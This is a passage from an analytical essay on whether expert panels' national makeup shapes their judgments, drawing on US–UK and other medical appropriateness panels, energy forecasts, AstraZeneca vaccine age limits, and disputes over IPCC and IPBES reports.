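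The literature would be a confound if it had reached the panel other than through the new members, for instance if the secretariat had commissioned a translation at the same time as they joined. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, warn of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers adjust for something that the cause itself has changed. If the appointments brought the literature to the panel, comparing only panels that had read the same studies would remove part of the appointments' effect.

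Researchers can still find out how much of the rise came from the studies by giving them to the original members. If they also move to 7, the studies account for the whole rise, and a search of the Bengali literature would have had the same effect as the new appointments. If they stay at 5, the new members must have contributed something else, such as a different reading of the studies or persuasive arguments. A move to 6 would suggest the studies alone account for half the rise.

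Medical researchers have done something similar. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* describes two panels that first rated spinal manipulation for back and neck pain in 2015. The organisers reconvened the same panels in December 2017 and January 2018, showed them new results on patients' preferences and on costs, and asked them to rate the treatment again. Changes in makeup can't explain any difference between the two sets of ratings. But more than two years had passed, so members may also have learned things from other sources.

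Nationality may also be a proxy for language skills and local experience, which selectors could look for directly. A Dutch hydrologist who reads Bengali and has worked in Dhaka might have brought the same studies. But giving the original members the papers is an imperfect substitute for appointing people who know how the data were collected. The members might dismiss an unfamiliar flood survey that a Bangladeshi colleague could have defended, and the experiment would then understate how much the evidence mattered.

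## Panels from different countries judging the same cases

Medical researchers have come closest to changing a panel's nationality while keeping its question the same. *Diagnosis and Treatment of Coronary Disease* (Brook, Kosecoff and colleagues, 1988) describes two panels of doctors, one American and one British, who rated two procedures for a series of heart patients described in detail. Each panel had nine members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Much of Heart Surgery Done in U.S. Deemed Unnecessary*. One procedure was coronary angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the heart's arteries and X-ray them to find blockages. The other was bypass surgery, in which surgeons attach new blood vessels to carry blood around the blockages. For each description, members rated how appropriate the procedure was from 1 to 9, judging only the possible benefit to the patient and ignoring cost.

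The researchers then used the ratings to assess real patients' procedures. In two groups of patients, 17 and 27 percent of the angiographies were inappropriate by the American panel's ratings, but 42 and 60 percent were by the British panel's. The bypass patients were 386 people in Washington state covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Of their operations, 13 percent (about 50) were inappropriate by the American ratings and 35 percent (about 135) by the British ratings. Both sets of ratings were applied to the same operations, so the difference came entirely from the panels.

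The panels agreed more than these percentages suggest, because they tended to put the cases in the same order. Suppose the Americans gave three patients median ratings of 8, 5 and 4, and the British gave them 7, 3 and 2. Both panels would rank the patients identically. But under the usual rules, a median of 1 to 3 makes a procedure inappropriate (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001, *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*), so the British panel would reject the procedure for two of the patients and the American panel for none. A modest difference in how much benefit doctors require can therefore greatly change the share of cases they reject.

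The British doctors also put more weight on a patient's symptoms and on how much medical treatment the patient had already received, which fits the way they worked. Fitch and colleagues cite Brook's 1999 testimony to a US Senate committee that British doctors performed one-seventh as many cardiac procedures as American doctors and that patients often waited a long time. A cardiologist with few operating slots has to keep them for people with severe symptoms whom drugs have not helped, and may come to see this as good medicine rather than rationing. An instruction to ignore cost would not undo that habit. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if Britain performed fewer operations partly because its doctors thought fewer were worthwhile.

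However, the British panel's standards differed from what British hospitals did. *The Appropriateness of the Use of Cardiovascular Procedures* (1993) covers 320 angiography patients and 319 bypass patients treated in the Trent region of England in 1987 and 1988. A substantial portion of the procedures were less than appropriate by both British and American criteria. Scarcity had not led local doctors to choose the patients a British panel would have chosen.

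Chance is a bigger problem, since Brook and colleagues had only one panel from each country. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the ratings of their randomly drawn American panels to real patients, the share of procedures judged inappropriate could be twice as high with one panel as with another. In Brook's study, the British panel's shares were 2.2 to 2.7 times the American panel's. That is only somewhat more than the variation Shekelle found by chance within one country, and all three of Brook's ratios come from the same 18 doctors. The gap probably reflects a real national difference, because it matches what is known about practice in the two countries. But a second British panel might have been much closer to the Americans.

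### Canadian and Swiss panels

Canadian doctors were also stricter than American ones, though by fewer percentage points. *Comparison of the appropriateness of coronary angiography and coronary artery bypass graft* applies criteria developed separately in the two countries to randomly selected patients in Ontario, British Columbia and New York State.

| Procedure and place | Inappropriate by Canadian criteria | Inappropriate by US criteria |
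|---|---|---|
| Angiography, Canada | 9% | 5% |
| Angiography, New York | 10% | 4% |
| Bypass surgery, Canada | 4% | 3% |
| Bypass surgery, New York | 6% | 2% |

The largest gap is six percentage points, against 33 in the British comparison. As ratios, though, the gaps for New York's patients are about as large as the British ones. The Canadian criteria rejected 2.5 times as many angiographies and three times as many bypass operations. These ratios are high partly because both sets of criteria rejected so few procedures. For most patients, the two countries' criteria gave the same result.

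Each country's criteria also made its own doctors look slightly better. New York had the higher rate of inappropriate procedures of both kinds by Canadian criteria, and Canada had the higher rate by American criteria. These differences are only one or two percentage points and could easily be chance, but they are also what one would expect if each panel took its own country's habits as normal.

American and Swiss doctors differed less. *Appropriateness of upper gastrointestinal endoscopy* (1997) compares an American and a Swiss panel that each rated about 500 scenarios for examining the gullet and stomach with a camera. The panels put 78 percent of the comparable scenarios in the same appropriateness category, with a kappa of 0.76, and had no major difference on 93 percent. Shekelle and colleagues' American panels had kappas of just over 0.5 when judging inappropriate use of two other procedures.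 The two studies used different categories, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the American-Swiss comparison shows little sign of national disagreement.

Only two-thirds of the endoscopy scenarios could be compared, which makes the agreement less impressive. If the two panels grouped patients differently where their clinical habits differed, the comparison left out some of the cases on which they were most likely to disagree. Two panels can also read the same words and imagine different patients because, as Fitch and colleagues warn, doctors in different countries may mean different things by a "positive stress test" or "high surgical risk".

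### A national difference that new evidence explained

The largest apparent gap between panels mostly disappeared when researchers accounted for when the panels met. *Appropriateness of coronary revascularization for patients with chronic stable angina* (2002) covers 2,363 patients referred to ten Dutch hospitals for bypass surgery or angioplasty, which widens a narrowed artery with a balloon. The researchers assessed the referrals using criteria from a 1991 Dutch panel and a 1998 European panel, both made up of cardiologists and heart surgeons.

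Among patients with chronic stable angina, a long-standing form of chest pain, 34.8 percent of the angioplasty referrals were inappropriate by the Dutch criteria and 6.1 percent by the European ones. Among patients with a recent heart attack, the figures were 28.1 and 0.9 percent. The two sets of criteria no longer differed significantly after the researchers reclassified two clinical factors, the form of the blockage and the intensity of drug treatment, in line with evidence published after the Dutch panel had met. This suggests that the gap reflected newer evidence rather than Dutch distrust of angioplasty.

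*Indications for coronary revascularisation* (Rigter, Meijler and colleagues, 1997) reports a statistical model of the Dutch panel's ratings that was used to work out how much each feature of a case contributed. For a reference patient with stable angina and a fairly simple blockage, angioplasty scored 5.8 (uncertain). If the blockage was long, twisted or otherwise hard to reach with a catheter, the score fell to 2.7 (inappropriate). New evidence about such blockages could therefore change the verdict on many patients even if the doctors' general attitude to angioplasty stayed the same.

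The Dutch result shows that a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between a national panel and an international one can come mainly from differences in the evidence they had. It doesn't account for the British–American gap, though, where the British panel's emphasis on symptoms fits a difference in practice.

### Thirteen doctors from five countries

Comparing members of a single panel avoids the problem of dates. Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, studied a panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The members rated angioplasty and bypass surgery in 842 scenarios.

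The panelists' ratings differed clearly by specialty. Surgeons rated angioplasty lower than the cardiologists, who perform it, by 0.64 points for patients in the middle of a heart attack and by 1.22 points for those with chronic stable angina. They rated bypass operations, which they perform themselves, 0.59 to 0.69 points higher than the cardiologists did. Of the five countries represented, Bernstein and colleagues found a particular pattern only among the Spanish members, who rated angioplasty significantly above the panel's average for three of the four conditions but rated bypass surgery similarly to everyone else.

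Rigter and colleagues found the same division between specialties within a single country, on a panel of six Dutch surgeons and six Dutch cardiologists. The surgeons rated angioplasty inappropriate compared with drug treatment in 59.1 percent of cases, and the cardiologists did so in 48.8 percent.

National panels often have different mixes of specialties. In studies of angioplasty and bypass surgery, an American panel had three surgeons, four cardiologists and two internists, while a Spanish panel had four surgeons, eight cardiologists and no internists. According to Fitch and colleagues, the Spanish organisers left internists out because internists don't take part in such decisions in Spain. Doctors tend to favour the procedures they perform, so two panels like these could disagree solely because of their mix of specialties.

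#### Was there no national difference, or too few doctors?

A panel of thirteen members from five countries averages two or three per country. If the specialties were about evenly split, a gap between one country and the rest would have to be roughly 20 to 40 percent larger than a gap between surgeons and cardiologists to be as easy to detect. A national difference as large as the 1.22 points between specialties might well have shown up, but a difference of half a point could easily have been missed.

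The large number of scenarios does little to solve this. If a Spanish cardiologist is enthusiastic about angioplasty in general, researchers can measure that doctor's enthusiasm precisely from 842 ratings but still learn little about other Spanish cardiologists. Landrum, McNeil and Silva (1999) examined a nine-member panel's ratings of 890 scenarios and found that some experts tended to give higher scores overall than others.

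The Dutch panel had the same kind of variation. Rigter and colleagues ranked its 12 members by their average ratings for each procedure. One cardiologist ranked first for angioplasty and third for bypass surgery, and one surgeon ranked fourth and second. Another cardiologist ranked 11th for both procedures, and another surgeon ranked 12th for both. The Dutch would have looked enthusiastic if a European panel had recruited the first pair and sceptical if it had recruited the second, even though both pairs represent the same two specialties. The Spanish result could have arisen in this way, or because Spain's members included more cardiologists than average.

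The panel process may also have removed national differences that existed beforehand. Members see how everyone rated the cases in the first round before they discuss them. In Rigter and colleagues' panel, the share of angioplasty cases on which the members agreed rose from 48.1 to 61.7 percent between the rounds, although nobody pressed them to reach consensus. A mixed panel could bring national views together in the same way. But a clear gap between surgeons and cardiologists remained after discussion, so discussion would have had to reduce national differences more than differences between specialties. Researchers could test this by comparing members' first-round ratings with their final ones.

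The choice of countries may matter too. The European panel had no Americans, so it couldn't repeat Brook and colleagues' comparison. British doctors may have differed from American doctors in the 1980s without differing much from Swedish or Dutch doctors in the 1990s. Bernstein and colleagues call their work a pilot study and say others should confirm it before multinational panels replace national ones. On this evidence, specialty clearly affects ratings, and nationality has at most a modest effect among these five countries.

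### Forecasts of energy costs

Heart panels judge whether to act, which depends on both what they expect to happen and how much benefit they consider enough. Expert elicitations come closer to measuring only what experts expect. Researchers ask each expert for a number, such as the future cost of a technology, and a range that shows how uncertain the expert is.

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three expert elicitations from the United States and Europe. After adjusting for other characteristics of the experts and the studies, it found that American experts expected nuclear costs in 2030 to be 22 percent lower than European experts did. The Americans were also less confident, giving wider ranges around their estimates. The type of employer mattered at least as much. Experts in industry expected costs 32 percent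 higher than academics did, and those in the public sector 14 percent higher. If one panel had been mostly professors and the other mostly engineers from reactor companies, their raw averages could have differed by more than the adjusted national gap.

The same three researchers and a fourth, Lu, pooled five studies of solar power with 65 experts in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2015). They found that the experts' nationality did not affect central estimates of the cost of solar panels in 2030. Some of their models suggested that Europeans gave wider ranges, the reverse of the result for nuclear power. Experts interviewed in person were also more optimistic than those who answered online.

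Americans therefore can't be generally more optimistic about energy technology or less sure of themselves. A national difference that appears for one technology but not another more likely comes from something specific, such as each country's experience of building reactors. Panel organisers could not correct for it with a single rule about which nationality to trust.

### Age limits for the AstraZeneca vaccine

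In the spring of 2021, governments had to decide who should receive AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of dangerous blood clots. On April 7 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, concluded that the clots were a very rare side effect and that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. The agency set no age limit, but national authorities made very different choices. France restricted the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, Germany to those 60 and over, and Sweden and Finland to those 65 and over. Britain's vaccine committee advised offering adults under 30 an alternative. Denmark stopped using the vaccine.

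The authorities shared most but not all of their data. British regulators had counted 79 cases after about 20 million doses, or roughly one in 250,000. Norwegian doctors had found five cases among about 130,000 people vaccinated, or one in 26,000. Norway had vaccinated many young health workers, its doctors may have looked harder for cases, and a rate based on only five cases is imprecise. Even so, an expert who gave special weight to Norwegian data could reasonably have estimated a higher risk than one who relied on British data.

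However, panels could set different age limits even if they agreed on the clotting risk. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at the University of Cambridge published figures to accompany the British decision. They compare the serious clots caused by the vaccine with the intensive care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks, per 100,000 people, when infection rates were low. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

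| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Serious clots caused | Admissions prevented per clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 71 |

A committee that only required the vaccine to prevent more harm than it caused would have set the limit at 30. One that thought a vaccine given to healthy people should prevent at least ten admissions for every clot would have set it at 40, and one that required 50 admissions per clot would have set it at 60. All three could have accepted every number in the table and differed only in how much harm they would tolerate.

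Local infection rates could also change a panel's recommendation. At the infection rate at the peak of Britain's second wave, the vaccine would have prevented 6.9 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties instead of 0.8, while the risk of clots would have stayed at 1.1 per 100,000. The same committee, with the same tolerance for harm, could then have recommended the vaccine for that group too.

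Supply mattered because the alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine was sometimes a different vaccine and sometimes several months without one. Denmark had other vaccines, had already vaccinated many of its most vulnerable people, and had its epidemic under control. Søren Brostrøm, who led the Danish Health Authority, said he would not have hesitated to use the AstraZeneca vaccine in the middle of a violent outbreak. That suggests Danish and British officials differed more in their circumstances than in how dangerous they thought the vaccine was.

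Some committees also changed their age limits within weeks. In January 2021 Germany's standing vaccine committee recommended the vaccine only for people under 65, because the trials had included few older people. By the end of March it recommended the vaccine mainly for people aged 60 and over. Britain's committee raised its threshold from 30 to 40 in May, when infections were low and other vaccines were available. New evidence and circumstances changed these limits by at least as much as many of the differences between countries, even though the committees had not replaced their members.

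These comparisons can't rule out an effect of national makeup. Tolerance for vaccine injuries may vary between countries, and committee members may share their own country's tolerance. To test this, researchers would have to ask the Danish and British committees to advise on both countries, giving both committees the same infection rates and vaccine supplies for each country. If Danish members still set a higher limit for Britain than British members did, nationality or something closely tied to it would be a plausible explanation.

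### From medical panels to global risk reports

The distinction between an estimate and a threshold applies to reports on global risks. When IPCC authors call an outcome "likely", they are estimating its probability, and their tolerance for harm should not affect that estimate. To call a risk unacceptable or a safeguard adequate, a panel must also decide how much harm is too much. The British and American doctors differed most visibly on that kind of decision. A panel's national makeup is therefore more likely to affect its decisions about acceptable harm than its probability estimates, although the nuclear forecasts show that estimates can differ too.

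The size of the medical differences does not apply to global panels. Brook and colleagues compared an all-British panel with an all-American one, whereas people selecting a global panel usually choose between mixed groups. Replacing a few members of a mixed panel changes its average rating only slightly.

Other features of global reports could make differences larger. Fitch and colleagues suspect that appropriateness panels are most reliable when they have solid research to extrapolate from. Reports on new risks often have little, so members' habits and chance have more room to affect the conclusions. Doctors on appropriateness panels also rate separate cases confidentially, while contributors to a global report have to agree on a text, so a persuasive or stubborn member can have more influence than one vote in nine. Organisers also give medical panels a list of cases, which members can revise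 but seldom have to invent. A study of their ratings therefore reveals little about whether experts from other countries would have noticed a risk missing from the list.

Medical researchers can sometimes check a panel's ratings against later results. In 1984 an American panel rated surgery to clear the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, when only one randomised trial existed. Fitch and colleagues report that six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 types of case and refuted none. If two national panels had disagreed about those cases, the trials could have shown which was right. Nobody can run such trials on a pandemic or the collapse of an ice sheet, so a disagreement between national groups about those risks may remain unresolved unless the event happens.

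## Which risks are covered in climate and biodiversity reports

Unlike members of medical panels, the authors of a climate or biodiversity report have to decide for themselves much of what to write about, within an outline that governments have agreed. People who think a report neglects a region's risks often blame the nationalities of its authors. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. The region has too few of the report's authors.
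2. Experts from the region know about risks that other authors overlook, or take those risks more seriously.
3. If appointed, those experts would have raised the risks.
4. The final report would have kept what they raised.

The shortage of authors is usually easy to show. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, for instance, 69 percent of authors came from the Global North, according to *Science for implementation*. But a headcount can't show that experts from the region know about different risks, that they would raise them, or that the report would keep them, and the argument fails if any of these three premises is false. If a reader gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, the chance that all three hold is only about 34 percent.

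### A forecast about Indigenous peoples

Researchers led from McGill University in Canada tested a version of this argument while the IPCC was still writing its 2014 report on climate impacts. In August 2011 they took the list of 309 people appointed to write or edit the report, then searched for anything these people had published between 2000 and 2010 on climate change and Indigenous peoples. The search covered English, French and Spanish and returned 2,168 articles, of which only 11 were relevant. Nine of the 309 people, or 2.9 percent, had written them, and those nine worked on six of the 30 chapters. The team predicted that the report would say little about Indigenous peoples unless the IPCC recruited contributors and reviewers who knew the subject.

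The forecast proved largely right when a second McGill-led team checked the finished report in 2016. The team found 382 uses of words that indicated Indigenous content, 60 percent more than in the previous report on impacts. However, the new report had 30 chapters and the old one 20, so the average per chapter rose only from about 12 to about 13. Most of the coverage was also shallow. In 70 percent of cases it was a general statement without details or examples, and in 68 percent it was a single sentence. Only two paragraphs discussed colonialism, oppression or racism, although research has linked these to some Indigenous communities living on land that is more exposed to climate change.

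The 2016 team also reported that chapters covered Indigenous peoples more fully when they had authors who had published on the subject. The link looks weaker when the two studies' figures are compared.

| Chapter | Authors with relevant publications, 2011 | Uses of Indigenous keywords in the finished chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Polar Regions | 2 | 59 |
| Human Security | 2 | 58 |
| Livelihoods and Poverty | 2 | 22 |
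| Africa | 1 | 19 |
| Adaptation Needs and Options | 1 | fewer than 10 |
| Terrestrial and Inland Water Systems | 1 | 0 |
| Australasia | 0 | 38 |
| Detection and Attribution of Observed Impacts | 0 | 31 |
| Central and South America | 0 | 21 |
| North America | 0 | 15 |

The two chapters with the most mentions of Indigenous peoples each had two such authors, but the chapter on land and inland water had one and no mentions. The Australasia chapter had none of these authors and the third most mentions. A chapter's subject could also explain both its number of mentions and its number of such authors. There is a lot of research on the Inuit for an Arctic chapter to draw on, and whoever chooses its authors will probably look for people who know that research.

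These studies test expertise much more directly than nationality, because the researchers checked authors' publications, not where they came from. A Canadian geographer with no Indigenous ancestry who had studied how Inuit hunters cope with thinning ice would have counted, but a Māori oceanographer who had written only about currents would not. Many Indigenous peoples live in rich countries such as Canada and Australia, so the IPCC could greatly increase the Global South's share of authors without adding anyone who knew about Indigenous peoples. It could also add that knowledge without changing any country's share, for example by choosing different authors from Canada.

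A report may leave out a people's own views even when some of its authors are experts on that people. The Polar Regions chapter had two of the nine authors with such expertise, but its section on polar bears relied only on scientific studies. Inuit hunters often see the bears' situation differently.

According to the first McGill study, reviewers made 37,185 comments on drafts of the IPCC's 2007 report on impacts. Only 115 of them, or 0.3 percent, concerned Indigenous peoples, and the authors accepted 98 of those. The main obstacle to covering the subject was that reviewers rarely raised it. However, an accepted comment may change only a few words. No reviewer could have added a chapter on Indigenous peoples to the 2014 report, because governments had already settled an outline without one.

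### Risks that few researchers have studied

An IPCC author who knows about a neglected risk still needs research to cite. Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, measured how unevenly that research covers the world. They trained a language model on 2,629 abstracts that people had classified, then used it to pick out roughly 100,000 relevant studies from about 600,000 search results. They mapped the studies onto a global grid and compared their locations with the places where human activity has at least partly caused changes in temperature or rainfall.

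| People living where human influence has changed temperature or rainfall, and researchers have published | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 studies per grid cell | 23% | 3% |
| At least 5 studies per grid cell | 50% | 88% |
| At least 20 studies per grid cell | 17% | 81% |

The people in the last row are also in the row above it. Studies of large areas add little to each cell, so a paper about all of Africa does not make every African district look well studied. A panel that relied on this literature would have far less to say about most low-income countries than about Germany, whatever its members' nationalities.

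The IPCC acknowledged in its 2021 report on physical climate science, quoted in Gebeily's *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*, that studies from developing countries are often not peer-reviewed or not in English, and that researchers tend to study regions that interest the Global North.

Whether missing literature counts against the nationality argument depends on why it is missing. A Mozambican author might find a government flood survey in Portuguese that others had missed, just as the Bangladeshi scientists in the earlier example brought studies in Bengali. The author could now cite the survey, because the IPCC began to consider such material in languages other than English for its latest assessment. Callaghan and colleagues searched only Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic work, so their map can't show how many such surveys exist.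 But if nobody has surveyed the floods, appointing a Mozambican author will not produce a survey in time. In parts of central Africa, researchers lack even the weather records needed to tell how the climate has changed.

The US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment had one chapter on Hawai'i and the US-affiliated Pacific islands and another on the US Caribbean, each with its own authors. Several of the assessment's maps still left these islands out because the data did not exist, as *Broadening diversity, equity, accessibility, and inclusion* recounts. The chapter authors could not fill these gaps, but both chapters included a box explaining how past underfunding and the legacy of colonialism had contributed to them.

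Authors may also know about a risk and have research to cite, yet have little chance to raise it. In The Intercept's *How Scientists From the “Global South” Are Sidelined at the IPCC*, Yamina Saheb, the energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship, and the economist Julia Steinberger describe how some authors in poorer countries broke lockdown rules to reach their offices when the pandemic moved IPCC meetings online, because their internet at home was too slow. Steinberger says that many dropped out altogether. Literature searches were another obstacle because the databases are expensive. One American university's libraries put the annual cost of Scopus at about $140,000 and of Web of Science at more than $212,000. Both women are critics of the IPCC and neither says exactly how many authors were affected, but an author who can't join a call or open a database is unlikely to add a risk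 to a chapter.

### The price of a life in the 1995 report

In 1995 the IPCC was finishing a chapter on what climate change would cost society. Its economists valued a death at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones, according to the journalist Fred Pearce's *Global row over value of human life* (1995). They based these figures on estimates of what people would pay to avoid a risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people in a rich country would pay $15 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. If people in a poor country could afford only $1 each, the same calculation would give $100,000.

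This method makes the world's total losses depend heavily on where people die. Suppose warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 100,000 in poor ones, and a fifth of the world's population lives in rich countries.

| Value placed on each death | Loss in rich countries | Loss in poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
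| $380,000 everywhere (the average, weighted by population) | $3.8 billion | $38 billion | $41.8 billion |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $15 billion | $150 billion | $165 billion |

With the chapter's values, the poor countries have ten times as many deaths but a smaller loss. The chapter's actual results were similar. The OECD countries, with about 20 percent of the world's people, suffered twice as much damage as the rest of the world, according to Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995).

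The valuations mattered because readers could take the chapter as advice on whether to act. It put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 percent. Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, said governments would conclude that doing little was cheaper.

At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries refused to approve a summary of the chapter. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. David Pearce, an economist at University College London and one of the chapter's authors, refused to revise it and called the dispute "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He argued that the IPCC had not asked his team for a common value, that an average would hardly change the overall conclusions,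 and that valuing everyone at the highest level had no scientific basis. Another author, Richard Tol, told Down To Earth that the IPCC's task was to review the literature, which was "largely silent".

How much averaging changes the total depends on where the deaths occur. In the example above, it raises the total by two-thirds because poor countries have four-fifths of the people but ten-elevenths of the deaths. If deaths were proportional to population, averaging would leave the total the same. Deaths were also only part of the damage the economists counted, so David Pearce may have been right about the overall figure. But averaging would still have changed which countries appeared to suffer most.

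The authors and critics did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries, so the governments' objections are weaker evidence than they seem that people from poor countries weigh harm differently. Down To Earth lists R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute among the economists responsible. One prominent critic, Michael Grubb, worked at a think tank in London. He told The Independent that the damage estimate was "ridiculously definite" and that the true cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to 25 percent of world output. Pachauri may have objected in private, but the chapter still included the unequal values. A British economist who rejected the usual method might have done more to keep them out than a second Indian economist who accepted it.

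The IPCC changed its approach. The *Summary for Policymakers* that governments eventually approved kept a section on social costs, as its contents list shows. In a 2001 report, the section *The Use of Average Damages* explained that many analysts found it unacceptable to use different values for different countries when the whole world had to decide the policy. It described applying one average to every country and cited an estimate of about $1 million. An IPCC report (2007) described using one average as a recommendation meant to treat all human beings as equal.

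By then there was published work on the question, some of it by the chapter's defenders. In *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997) proposed to correct for unequal incomes by giving each person's losses an "equity weight". In a simple version, the weight is the world's average income divided by the person's own income, so a dollar lost by someone with a fifteenth of another person's income counts 15 times as much. If people's willingness to pay to avoid death is proportional to their income y, the value of a life is ky, where k is a constant. Multiplying by the weight gives ky × ȳ/y = kȳ, where ȳ is the world average income, and this is the same for everyone. These weights therefore produce a single value of life that is still based on willingness to pay. Fankhauser and colleagues also found that some other weights would lower the estimate of global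 damage, and that a single value does not fit every defensible view of welfare.

The treatment of deaths therefore changed after governments of poorer countries objected and some of the original authors published new work. Neither step required a different mix of authors. The argument continues. In 2026, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters reviewed how 515 studies of the cost of carbon emissions deal with inequality and the loss of life.

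### Inequality in the IPCC's scenarios

The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions led to a similar dispute. For that report, the IPCC collected modelling teams' scenarios for how the world could limit global warming. In *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024) examined 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C. In all of them, today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions still exist in 2050.

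In *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (2025), Kanitkar and Jayaraman give average incomes for ten world regions in the scenarios with the strictest temperature limit. Between 2020 and 2050, income per person rises from $55,000 to $72,000 in the richest region and from $3,000 to $9,000 in the poorest. The ratio between the two falls from 18 to 8, but the gap grows from $52,000 to $63,000. Critics and defenders can therefore use the same scenarios to show that inequality grows or shrinks. Saheb, who prefers to compare housing, told The Intercept that in a typical projection, floor space per person rises from about 60 to 65 square metres in North America by 2050, while in Africa it barely exceeds 10.

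Most of the models calculate the cheapest way to reach a climate target. If planting trees in Asia costs less than burning less gas in North America, the model's solution will be to plant the trees. Planting on a large scale can take land from food crops, and Kanitkar and Jayaraman point to studies in which more people risk going hungry as a result. The headline figures on emissions don't show this risk.

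Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, told The Intercept he was highly confident that researchers from the Global South would have produced fairer scenarios with the same resources. His claim is about the people who build the models, most of whom are not IPCC-appointed authors. A team in Brazil produced 6 percent of the 556 scenarios, and teams in rich countries produced the rest. Two institutes, one in Germany and one in Austria, together produced 49 percent.

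The Brazilian scenarios offer a small test of Hickel's claim. In the strictest group of scenarios, Brazil's model places 148 of 227 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide removal, or 65 percent, in developing countries. The share in the other models ranges from 68 percent, in a version of the German model, to 84 percent, in a version of the Austrian one. The Brazilian model's share is the lowest, as Hickel might expect, but only by about three percentage points. One model can't settle the question, though it suggests that a team from the Global South will not necessarily distribute removal very differently. If most teams look for the cheapest cuts, replacing some of them with teams from other countries may matter less than changing what the models are set up to do.

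The IPCC's rules could also have excluded fairer scenarios, wherever the modellers worked. Modellers submitted 2,425 scenarios, and the IPCC based its analysis on 1,202. To qualify, a scenario had to come from a model, run to at least 2100, and include both energy and land use. A scenario that shared out emissions fairly but stopped at 2050 would not have qualified.

Kanitkar and Jayaraman built alternative scenarios in which rich countries cut emissions faster and poor countries have more time. For the 1.5°C limit, total carbon dioxide emissions from 2020 to 2050 are 487 or 488 billion tonnes, almost the same as the 486 billion in the IPCC's middle scenario. This shows that the same total can be divided differently, but not that rich countries could manage the faster cuts. The critics accept the IPCC's estimate of how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit, but object to how the scenarios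 divide it among countries.

#### The modellers' replies

The IPCC's summary said that the scenarios were not forecasts and that most of them "do not make explicit assumptions about global equity." *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* describes the scenarios as "agnostic" about who should pay. If a model puts a solar farm in Kenya because it is cheap to build there, Germany could still pay for it. This answers part of the criticism, but the payments would have to be enormous. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions and acknowledges that governments would fight over the payments.

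Pachauri and colleagues, many of whom build or use these models, concede that modelling groups are concentrated in Europe, North America and Japan, and that their own positions, mostly in well-funded Northern institutions, give them blind spots. But they say the models can include limits based on fairness if someone writes them into the scenario. Otherwise, the models tend to default to the lowest cost. The researchers add that in the most widely used storyline, income inequality already falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years. If so, the scenarios may be too optimistic about how fast inequality will fall, even though the future they describe is still very unequal.

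Changes in climate diplomacy may also explain why modellers gave fairness so little attention in the scenarios. According to Pachauri and colleagues, modellers did more work on sharing the burden under the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for developed countries. They did less before the 2022 report, possibly because each country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement. The Global South's share of IPCC authors rose over the same period, so a shortage of Southern authors can't explain the decline.

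Experts can also reach conclusions that cost their own countries more. The EU's scientific advisory board on climate change used many of the same kinds of models when it recommended a target for 2040. The board treated fairness as a criterion and, because of Europe's large past emissions, advised cuts of 90 to 95 percent from 1990 levels. These cuts are deeper than the middle of the range in the scenarios and deeper than the cheapest global plan would require of Europe.

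### "Mother Earth" in the IPBES framework

At IPBES, a dispute about values changed the framework that every author uses, a diagram with definitions that connects nature, human institutions and people's quality of life. *Expertise for policy-relevant knowledge* (2023), a study of IPBES's training material, calls the framework an "obligatory point of passage" because new authors have to learn it and apply it in their assessments. A change to the framework can therefore affect many reports, while a new author usually affects only one chapter.

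Governments adopted the framework in December 2013. Bolivia, whose laws recognise the rights of Mother Earth, had objected to treating nature mainly as a supplier of "ecosystem services", a term that many economists and ecologists use for benefits such as clean water and pollination. The adopted version includes "Mother Earth" beside "biodiversity and ecosystems" as a name for nature, and "nature's gifts" beside "ecosystem goods and services". Authors can use whichever terms suit the people they are writing about.

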